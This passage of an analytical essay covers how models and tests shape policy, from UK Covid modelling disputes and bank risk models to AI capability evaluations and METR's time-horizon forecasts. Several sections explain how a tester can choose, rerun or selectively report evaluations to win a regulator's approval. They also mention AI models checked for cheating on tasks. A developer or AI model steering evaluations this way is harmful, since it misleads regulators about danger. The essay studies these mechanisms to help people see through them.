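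The lockdown may not have depended heavily on the modelling. Three days after the press conference, Whitty told MPs that much of his advice did not rest on significant forward modelling (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). England had 536 Covid patients in hospital on 7 September, over 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 by 3 November. The number had doubled about twice in the previous month, and two more doublings would have brought it to about 40,000. Vallance, who gave evidence with Whitty, said that the modelling groups had reached a consensus only on the next six weeks, and that if nothing changed, deaths might match the first wave by mid-December.

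Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that ministers can hardly reject a warning that hospitals are about to be overrun. He also asked whether the projections fully accounted for the regional restrictions, since positive tests in Liverpool had fallen by almost half since early October. Whitty replied that the fall was mainly among young adults, while infections were still rising in older people, who were much more likely to need a hospital bed.

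The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) criticised the government for publishing the sources of the charts three days late and for citing the worst-case scenario without sharing its data and assumptions. Lord Bethell, answering for the government in Hansard's *Covid-19* (2020), blamed how quickly it had called the press conference. Osborne's *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’* (2020) reported that Vallance expressed regret if the handling of the data had caused public concern. He also insisted that the aim was "not to frighten people", according to Goodenough in the Spectator.

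The 4,000-a-day chart is a fairly clear case of a model being used to justify policy. The government could have removed it without weakening its argument, which relied on patient numbers and the six-week projections. Hallett concluded that ministers failed to grasp the difference between scenarios and forecasts, and that the worst-case scenarios formed part of the public justification for the lockdown. The modellers then took the blame when the "predictions" didn't come true. Deaths in England did pass 1,000 a day in January 2021, but only after the lockdown had ended and a more infectious variant had spread, so they can't show whether the curves, which assumed no change, were right or wrong.

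### Who chose the Omicron scenarios?

A year later, in December 2021, the dispute was about a missing scenario, in which the new Omicron variant was milder than the previous variant, Delta. Omicron was spreading very quickly, and nobody yet knew how severe it was. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine assumed it was as severe as Delta and projected roughly 25,000 to 75,000 deaths in England by the end of April 2022 if the government took no further measures. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan noted early signs from South Africa that Omicron was milder. They calculated that, if so, Covid patients would occupy only about a third as many beds as at the peak in January 2021.

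On 18 December Fraser Nelson, the editor of the Spectator, asked Graham Medley, a professor at the London School and co-chair of SPI-M-O, on Twitter why the modellers had left out a scenario with a milder Omicron. Medley asked what the point would be and wrote that decision-makers are generally "only interested in situations where decisions have to be made". Nelson asked whether the modellers therefore considered only bad outcomes that required restrictions. Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model," and described a dialogue in which policy teams explained what they needed.

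Nelson and others took this as an admission that modellers produced whatever the government wanted. Some of the inquiry's evidence supports them. Vallance told MPs in 2020 that the groups behind the October curves "were given" their assumptions about how fast the virus would spread, and that officials would commission an agreed worst case if they wanted one. Angela McLean, SPI-M-O's other co-chair, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that her main role was to be the go-between for modellers and civil servants. But Hallett found that much of the committee's work was uncommissioned, and that its members often brought their own analyses to meetings.

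Medley defended the scenarios by saying that they exist to inform decisions and aren't forecasts. This defence works well for an official deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, who mainly needs to know how bad things might get. It works less well when the decision is whether to restrict people's lives. Suppose restrictions would do 10 units of harm, and would prevent 30 units if Omicron is severe but only 2 if it is mild. If there is a 50% chance that it is severe, restrictions prevent 16 units on average and are worth imposing. If the chance is 20%, they prevent only 7.6 and aren't worth imposing. To make this comparison, an official needs to see both scenarios and have some idea of how likely each is.

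The charge has a problem too, because ministers in England didn't do what the scenarios seemed to recommend. SPI-M-O's scenarios at the time had deaths peaking at between 600 and 6,000 a day without further measures. The cabinet met on 20 December and decided against new restrictions for England, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened theirs after Christmas. Deaths across the UK peaked at under 300 a day. If officials had ordered evidence to support restrictions, they didn't persuade the ministers who had to impose them. And in March 2020, the modellers' sense of what the government wanted had pushed them towards milder measures.

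### How a model can give one measure the credit

Governments also need models to find out what their measures achieved. Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They estimated that the measures together had averted about 3.1 million deaths and that lockdown alone had cut transmission by 81%. In a reply, *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Soltesz and colleagues reran the model's code. They had no doubt that the measures had reduced the spread, but argued that the data could not show how much each one had contributed.

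The dispute turns on how the model converts deaths into effects.

1. It works backwards from deaths to infections. People who die of Covid-19 do so about three weeks after infection on average, but the delay varies a lot, so deaths give a blurred picture of when infections began to slow.
2. It then estimates R, the average number of people each infected person infects. R starts at a level R₀ and can change only on days when a government introduces a measure: *R = R₀ × exp(−sum of the effects of the measures in force)*. If people gradually become more careful by themselves, the formula has no separate term for it.
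3. Suppose R is 3, people halve their contacts voluntarily in the week before a lockdown, and the lockdown then halves R again, to 0.75. If the lockdown is the only measure to start around then, it gets credit for the entire fall. Its estimated effect is a 75% cut, although its true effect was 50%.
4. Suppose the government also closed schools a few days earlier. The same fall could then be a 75% cut from closing schools and nothing from lockdown, or the reverse, or 50% from each. Since the deaths are too blurred to separate these possibilities well, the answer depends heavily on other assumptions, such as how similar a measure's effect is in different countries.

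The model attributed nearly all of the fall in transmission to lockdown in ten of the countries. Sweden had no lockdown, yet transmission fell there too. The model allowed for an additional effect from the last measure in each country. In Sweden that was a ban on public events, so the ban appeared to work almost as well there as lockdown did elsewhere. The same ban appeared to do almost nothing in the other ten countries. Bans on events are unlikely to have worked so differently in Sweden, and the model probably tended to attribute the fall to whichever measure came last.

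Flaxman and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that measures introduced in quick succession are hard to separate, and that only lockdown's effect was identifiable. They stood by that effect in their published reply to Soltesz. Using data from many countries helps separate the measures, because the gaps between them varied, but it doesn't separate lockdown from the voluntary changes that came just before it in most of those countries. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) relaxed the model's assumptions about how R could change and found that British infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. This suggests that milder measures and voluntary caution had done more than the original estimates implied, though it doesn't show that the lockdown was useless.

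The figure of 3.1 million is also weak because it is the difference between the deaths that occurred and those in a simulation where nobody changes their behaviour. Flaxman and colleagues said that people would have become more careful, so the simulation overstates the deaths. A politician who says that lockdowns saved three million lives credits one measure with the whole figure and treats an unrealistic simulation as what would otherwise have happened.

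The inquiry itself made a similar mistake. Its summary stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the certainty. Ferguson had also confirmed to the regulator that the simulation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the summary attributed their combined effect to the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence.

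Critics of lockdown prefer a lower estimate. UnHerd (2025) called the 48% claim "simply not credible" and cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. But an average across many places and dates is a poor guide to the effect of acting a week earlier in England in March 2020. If infections double every five days, they grow about 2.6-fold in a week, so acting a week earlier could plausibly halve the deaths, provided that the measures caused the growth to stop.

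### Two accounts of what went wrong

In *Mathematical models as public troubles in COVID-19 infection control*, the sociologists Rhodes and Lancaster (2020) followed the projections of prominent models as they moved from research into politics and the media. They treat models as "boundary objects", a sociological term for things that several groups can use together while understanding them differently. For example, when Ferguson told MPs on 25 March that deaths might stay below 20,000, some commentators accused him of retreating from the figure of 510,000 in Report 9. But that figure was for a country that did nothing, and the report also contained lower projections for a country that suppressed the virus, which Britain had by then decided to do.

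Rhodes and Lancaster conclude that evidence should adapt as events unfold and that public concerns are part of how it is made, not a distraction. Their account explains why a correct label on a chart isn't enough. It is less useful to a minister who needs to know whether a projection is accurate because, however people interpreted it, the highest October curve was nearly five times too high on 1 November.

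Saltelli and 21 colleagues offered more practical advice in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020). They complained that political rivals often use models to support predetermined agendas. They argued that modellers should test how far their results depend on their assumptions, and resist adding detail that makes a model look more accurate than it is. Modellers should also be open about how their own interests and training frame the question, consider what harm a precise-looking number could do, and say what they don't know.

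The advice about framing applies directly to Omicron, where the question was who had decided which scenarios were worth modelling. Some of the other advice is hard to follow in an emergency. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested Imperial's model in the way Saltelli's group wanted. They found that 19 of its 940 parameters mattered most, and that uncertainty about those parameters could grow by up to 300% in the results. The findings appeared almost a year after the first lockdown, and varying the parameters could not show whether the model's structure was wrong.

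Openness doesn't always prevent misuse. Report 9 listed its assumptions and warned of very large uncertainties, and the October slide stated in capitals that it was not a forecast, but both were still misunderstood. Demands for more testing can also be a political tactic, because a government that doesn't want to act can always say the model isn't ready.

### From epidemics to AI

Epidemic modellers had frequent data. Critics took two days to show that one of the October curves was much too high, and Whitty could make the case for a lockdown using patient counts. Someone who forecasts an AI catastrophe in the 2030s has no equivalent count. Narrower AI forecasts are easier to check, since analysts can record how many cyberattacks involve AI or how often new models complete a given task. But those figures are only indirect evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

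Epidemic modellers also understood the basic mechanism. People catch the virus from other people, and infections grow if R is above 1. Even so, competent groups with the same data produced very different curves. Researchers don't agree on how a more capable AI model would lead to catastrophe, or whether it would, and they have no quantity like R to measure. An AI risk forecast therefore depends more on the forecaster's assumptions, whether the forecaster expects disaster or expects little to happen.

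The problems with commissioning can arise without data or a mechanism, so they carry over to AI more easily. An agency that asks only how an AI model could cause a disaster won't learn how likely the model is to be harmless, and a company that asks only about attacks its safeguards can stop won't learn about other attacks. Analysts may also leave out options they assume nobody will accept, as SPI-M-O did with lockdowns. For AI, such options could be a long halt to development or releasing a powerful model with few restrictions.

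As with pandemic measures, it is hard to divide credit among AI safeguards. If a company adds a filter, retrains its model and bans suspicious accounts in the same week, and misuse then falls, it can't tell which change worked or whether the attackers went elsewhere. Introducing the changes at different times, or for different groups of users, would help it tell, though a company that feared serious harm might reasonably refuse to wait.

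## How can an honest test be built to give the wanted answer?

The British modellers who left out a scenario with a mild Omicron falsified nothing, but the choice of scenarios limited what ministers could learn from the results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an interested party can gain by choosing what to test, even when it must truthfully report whatever it finds.

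"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. She then convicts 60% of the time, and half of the people she convicts are innocent. She knows how he designed the investigation and reasons correctly, since an incriminating result does raise the chance of guilt to 50%.

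### A developer's test and an advocate's test

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a developer may release an AI model. Both think there is a 40% chance it is dangerous. The regulator allows release only if that chance is at most 20%, so without further evidence she refuses. The developer wants to release the model whether or not it is dangerous, and chooses the test. For 100 such models, 60 of them safe, a perfect test and the test that best serves the developer compare as follows.

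| | Perfect test | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Models released | 60 | 75 |
| Dangerous share of released models | 0% | 20% |

The developer's test passes every safe model and 37.5% of the dangerous ones. If 40 of every 100 models are dangerous, 75 pass, and 15 of those are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the probability of danger from 40% to exactly 20%, which is low enough for the regulator to allow release. As a result, the regulator allows release 75% of the time instead of 60%.

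The developer can't get more than 75 models released, because at least 80% of the released models must be safe and only 60 are safe (60/0.8 = 75). If the test passed half of the dangerous models, a pass would leave a 25% probability of danger and the regulator would refuse them all. In general, if the initial probability of danger is *p* and the regulator's limit is a lower number *t*, the highest possible release rate is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*).

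The regulator gains nothing from this test, and all the benefit goes to the developer. A limit of 20% implies that she considers releasing a dangerous model four times as bad as blocking a safe one. If blocking one safe model counts as one unit of harm, blocking all 100 models without testing does 60 units of harm, because 60 of them are safe. If she relies on the developer's test, she releases 15 dangerous models, which also does 15 × 4 = 60 units of harm.

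An advocate of restrictions can do the same in the other direction. Suppose that each model has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the regulator restricts a model if that chance reaches 50%. Without a test she restricts nothing, and with a perfect test she restricts 10 models in 100. The advocate offers a test that flags every dangerous model and one safe model in nine. It flags 10 dangerous models and 10 of the 90 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous and the regulator restricts all 20, twice as many as with a perfect test. Again she is no better off than without a test. Her 50% threshold implies that restricting a safe model is as bad as failing to restrict a dangerous one, so the harm of restricting 10 safe models cancels the benefit of restricting 10 dangerous ones.

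### Why sharp thresholds help the tester

The regulator's average belief after a test must equal her belief before it, however the test is designed. The developer's test leaves her at 20% three-quarters of the time and at 100% the rest of the time, which averages to the 40% she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that this is the only constraint on the tester if the regulator reasons correctly.

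It gives a simple way to find the best test, using a graph of the developer's chance of release against the regulator's belief that the model is dangerous. The chance is 1 up to a belief of 0.2 and 0 beyond that. A string stretched over the top of the graph slopes straight down from 1 at a belief of 0.2 to 0 at a belief of 1. At the starting belief of 0.4, the string's height is 0.75, which is the best release rate the developer can get.

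The gap between the string and the line exists because the regulator's decision jumps at a threshold. Suppose she instead let the developer serve a share of its customers equal to the probability that the model is safe. The developer would then serve 60% of them on average whichever test it chose, so it would gain nothing by steering. A graded response makes less sense when a small release is nearly as dangerous as a large one, for example because users could copy the model.

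The theory also predicts which errors an interested tester will choose. The developer's test fails only dangerous models but passes some of them too, so a model that passes is only just acceptable. The advocate's test makes the opposite error, flagging some safe models, so a clean result is conclusive but a flag only just justifies a restriction. An outsider can therefore ask which kind of mistake a test tends to make and who benefits from it. Errors that benefit the tester don't prove steering, because a careful agency might deliberately use a cheap test that flags many safe models and then examine the flagged models more thoroughly.

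### Six choices in a real evaluation

Most capability evaluations involve at least six choices that can skew the result, and a reasonable person could defend either version of each. For example, a two-day test might pass three in eight dangerous models because the testers had too little time to bring out the models' abilities, though no developer would openly propose a test with that error rate. An advocate's broad definition of "dangerous help" might wrongly flag one safe model in nine.

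| Choice | Makes the danger look smaller | Makes the danger look larger |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Count only help that lets a beginner build a known weapon | Count any help with work that could contribute to a weapon |
| Tasks | Long practical projects with unfamiliar equipment | Exam questions with answers in textbooks |
| Elicitation | One attempt per task, with safeguards on | Best of many attempts, with safeguards off |
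| Comparison group | People with a search engine and last year's AI model | People with no help |
| Threshold | The model must match experts on every task | The model must match experts on any task |
| Reporting | Average score and absolute change in risk | Best score and relative change in risk |

Elicitation can greatly change a result. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. The right number of attempts depends on the threat. An attacker trying to break into a server can often try again and will know when an attempt has worked. Someone following a model's instructions for handling a pathogen may have neither advantage.

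A model's measured "uplift" depends on the comparison group. Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmful task with a search engine, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 points over last year's model. The smaller figure is the right measure of what this release adds. But if a company compares each model only with the one before, many small increases could add up without the company ever reporting a large one.

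A small study can also miss a real effect. If a model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, a trial with ten people in each group will usually find no statistically significant difference, and testers who want to reassure people can truthfully report that. Testers who want to alarm people can measure many outcomes. If they check 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant increase in harmful ability even when the model has no effect. And if a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%, testers can report either that it triples the risk or that it adds two percentage points.

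Six choices with two options each make 64 possible tests. A tester who wants a particular answer needs only one test that gives it, and can then explain each choice separately. Checking whether the choices all favor the same answer is therefore more informative than arguing about any one of them.

### What if the regulator doesn't know the design?

In the theory, the regulator knows the test's design, including how often it makes each kind of error, and the developer can't alter or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think drug trials come close to meeting these conditions, because researchers must register the design before they enrol patients. AI evaluations often don't meet them. Even the testers may not know what share of dangerous models their test would miss, because they have few models known to be dangerous.

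If the regulator wrongly believes that the developer's test is perfect, she will accept any pass. The developer could then use a test that every model passes, and she would release all 100, including the 40 dangerous ones. If she knows that she doesn't understand the test, she may ignore it. Then even a developer with an excellent test can't get its safe models released, so it has a good reason to disclose the test's design.

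Hiding results does less harm if the regulator knows which tests the developer ran. The developer would have published a pass, so she can infer a failure when it publishes nothing. But she can't infer anything from a test she doesn't know about. Suppose a dangerous model has an independent 37.5% chance of passing each time, and the developer secretly runs the test up to three times and reports a pass if it gets one. About 76% of dangerous models will then pass. The regulator will release 90 models in 100, and a third of them will be dangerous. An advocate who reruns the other test up to three times, and reports only a flag, will get 37 models in 100 restricted, and nearly three-quarters of those will be safe.

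The power to alter test results can hurt the party that holds it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose report is sometimes official and sometimes dictated by a political leader, and a firm that can't tell which it is reading. The same problem can arise when a test is perfect but the developer can change some failures into passes. If the regulator knows that the developer can change up to 37.5% of failures, she will still accept a pass. If it can change half, a pass will leave a 25% probability of danger, and she will not allow any release. The developer would then do better if an outside laboratory reported the results.

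*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows how the obvious remedy, making developers hand over everything they find, can backfire. In its example, a bank needs a regulator's permission to make a $1 investment. The investment's average net value is −$0.80, −$0.20, −$0.20 and +$0.60 in four equally likely states of the world. Because the bank's shareholders don't bear all of its losses, they want to invest in the second state as well as the fourth. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that only reveals whether it is the first state.

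If the regulator will see every model, the bank builds only the crude one. The regulator then permits the investment in the last three states because it is worth making on average, and the expected value to society is $0.05. If the regulator lets the bank keep a second model private, the bank shows her the crude one but uses the detailed one to avoid investing in the third state, where neither of them wants the investment. The expected value rises to $0.10. But this result depends on how much the bank gains from knowing more. When Leitner and Yilmaz reduce the bank's debt from $1 to $0.80, the bank builds the detailed model even though the regulator will see it, and full monitoring becomes the best policy.

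An AI company that had to report every internal test could similarly decide not to test for certain abilities. But a company that needs those tests to build a good product would probably run them anyway.

The theory also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs. If the regulator in the release example privately thinks the probability of danger is 50%, a pass on the developer's test lowers that only to 27%, and she refuses release whatever the result. People disagree far more than this about AI risk, so a developer that doesn't know the regulator's views would need to offer a more accurate test to be confident of persuading her. This limits how much a developer can steer a sceptical regulator.

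### Tests that developers train for

Two papers from 2026 apply related theory to AI. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, the AI system is the informed party and chooses what to reveal to a human with different interests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* is closer to the regulator's problem. Its main result is that a regulator who sees only a model's answers to a limited set of questions can design rules that achieve their goal if the patterns of results that count as non-compliant form a "credal set". Roughly, this means that any mixture of two non-compliant patterns must also be non-compliant.

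*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who designs a test and a developer who changes its model in response. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs but knows only some of the relevant tasks. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If it instead draws a task at random and keeps the choice secret, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. This can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if the developer believes the evaluator might know them.

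The benefit depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4*B* × TV. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from what society needs. If the guess matches society's needs exactly, the loss is zero.

A test becomes less secret as the evaluator publishes results. Using more tasks in each round makes the scores more reliable, because the variance of the average falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of tasks per round, but it also reveals more of the test. In one version of the model with *N* possible tasks, the upper limit on the loss after *t* rounds is 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 possible tasks, that limit reaches half its maximum after 40 rounds at 10 tasks a round, but after only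 10 rounds at 40 tasks a round. The evaluator can counteract this by finding and filling gaps in the test, for example by following up users' complaints.

Truong and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation with 400 tasks based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used four of them. Publishing more of those 90 tasks never got the developer to work on the other four skills. A developer that faced a random draw of tasks came close to the best possible result, but only if it knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator corrected the test, in which case it peaked and then declined.

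The simulated developer responds to incentives exactly as the theory predicts, so the simulation can't show how real companies would respond. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, secrecy made three of 13 benchmarks worse guides to what consumers needed. Truong and colleagues also assume an evaluator that acts in society's interest. A partisan evaluator could use secrecy to hide a slanted choice of tasks, whether it wanted models to look safe or dangerous. The regulator needs to know the test's design to interpret the result, but the developer must not know it in advance. An evaluator can meet both needs by showing the regulator everything and publishing tasks only after retiring them.

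### Banks that estimate their own risk

For years, banking supervisors have let banks design tests of themselves. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer lower requirements. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could calculate part of the requirement with their own models. The most important number was the estimated probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to check it against actual defaults every year.

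*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied corporate loans from 2008 to 2012 by the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. A firm's probability of default doesn't depend on which bank is lending to it, so two banks should give similar estimates for the same firm.

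Estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22–29% lower when they counted towards the capital requirement. Correcting an error of that size would raise the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%. Because this comparison holds the firm and year constant, it rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the recession surprised everyone.

The estimates that counted were also too low. They put the probability of default at 1.8% on average, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. Where the estimates didn't count, they averaged 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loans defaulted each year. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of the loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

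The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, and the difference remained when the researchers compared loans to the same firm. This suggests that someone in the bank knew about the risk missing from the official estimate. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

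Banks underestimated defaults more on loans they made after the reform. By 2010, estimates for these loans fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before the reform. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so the underestimates mostly didn't come from lowering old figures. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, once doing so meant holding more capital. They stress that their paper is not about fraud. A supervisor-approved model could produce low estimates because of what staff entered or left out.

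*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) exam
ines American loans that several banks had made jointly, using a sample of 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. It compares each bank's risk estimate for a loan with the median estimate for that loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

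Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower default probabilities. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change required capital by about a third. The link was stronger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. It also held within the same bank over time, so lasting differences in banks' appetite for risk don't explain it.

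Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, so their study can't show whose estimates were right. Disagreement alone is weak evidence that banks steered their estimates. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large American banks gave very different estimates for shared loans, but only a few were systematically higher or lower than the rest.

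The German and American results also differ on which borrowers' risk was understated most. The capital requirement rises steeply with the first small increases in default probability and then more slowly. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for the safest borrowers, and explained that a small reduction there saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks shaded their estimates more for risky borrowers, and explained that saving the same amount there takes a bigger reduction. The studies measured different things, so both may be right, but an explanation that fits either pattern gets less support from each. The comparison between estimates that counted toward capital requirements and estimates that didn't is much stronger evidence.

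### JPMorgan's new model

A bank can also replace the whole model. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) examined trading-risk models and found that banks that had underreported risk more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model with higher capital requirements. After American regulators changed their rules to capture trading risk better, banks underreported risk by 50% more and reported 35% less risk.

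The 2013 Senate subcommittee report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* describes the best-known switch. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office was breaking its limit on "value at risk", an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to positions that eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published first-quarter figure from $67 million to $129 million.

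The bank had started work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, and believed that the old one overstated the risk. But staff knew in advance that approving the new model would bring the office back under its limit. The new model also relied on spreadsheets updated by hand and contained calculation errors, so the case involved plain mistakes as well as a convenient choice of method. Since the change reduced the measured risk without reducing the positions, someone should have asked for the old model's figure alongside the new one.

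### How far does the parallel hold?

Like these banks, AI companies often test their own products, know more about them than any regulator does, and can save money when a result falls on the favourable side of a threshold. The bank studies show that official approval and annual checks don't remove the problem. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules that leave less room for discretion, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. But such a ratio requires the same capital for safe and risky loans, the fault Basel II was supposed to fix. An AI rule based on the amount of computing power used in training has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure what the model can do.

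A bank saves a little capital whenever it lowers an estimate, so it has a reason to lower thousands of them slightly. An AI company facing a single threshold, by contrast, gains little from steering the result when its model is far above or below the threshold, but a great deal when the model is close. We should therefore look hardest at results that fall just short of a threshold, or just over it if the tester wants a restriction.

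AI evaluators also have no record of outcomes like the one that exposed the German banks, because nobody has counted the dangerous AI models that passed a test. Outsiders can more easily copy the American design and compare several testers' results for the same model, if all the testers have access to it.

The bank evidence also comes only from banks that gained from low estimates. Under the theory, an advocate of restrictions has the same opportunities as a developer, but we can't learn from these studies how often advocates take them.

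## How do AI forecasts enter policy arguments?

Forecasters make as many defensible choices as testers do, and usually wait much longer to learn whether they chose well. Researchers could compare the German banks' estimates with actual defaults within a year. If an analyst predicts that AI will automate most office work by 2035, ministers may have to act long before anyone can check the prediction, though they can ask how the analyst arrived at the date.

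### Where the dates come from

Some forecasts come from surveys of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Framing a question differently can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years. Advocates of urgent action and advocates of waiting could therefore both quote this survey accurately.

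Other forecasters extrapolate a trend by plotting some measure of AI ability against time and extending the line. Those who build simulation models instead try to represent what drives the trend. They typically estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need and project when developers will be able to afford it. Some also assume that AI will speed up AI research, which brings the projected date forward. Estimates of the inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, can differ by factors of thousands.

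Narrative scenarios turn such assumptions into a story. They are easier to remember than a probability distribution, and they make the author spell out who does what and when. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, even though it may make the story more convincing.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend people cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR expects a model to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method.

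1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. In early 2026 it had about 230, from one second to more than 20 hours long.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
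3. The AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. In a simplified version, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is *1/(1 + t/h)*, where *h* is the time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. (In the real version, the steepness of the curve also varies between models.)
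5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits an exponential trend.

In March 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks, or 167 hours of work, in 2030. Progress then sped up, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks to test with.

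In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace they would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, and at the old pace in early 2028. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

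Small changes in assumptions can greatly alter long-range forecasts. Ten more doublings from a 40-hour week would bring models to tasks that take a person about 20 years. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, that takes 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes 57. In a simulation model by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, changing a parameter of this kind moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding between 2028 and 2050. That example comes from METR's January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), in which one of the measure's main authors wrote that there was little data to settle the parameter.

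### What the chart can't show

METR's own warnings cover most of the ways people misuse the chart. A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace a worker for a day. The tasks are closer to what a new hire could do without knowing the project, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. The January note put them 40–100 times lower for tasks that require viewing and using a screen.

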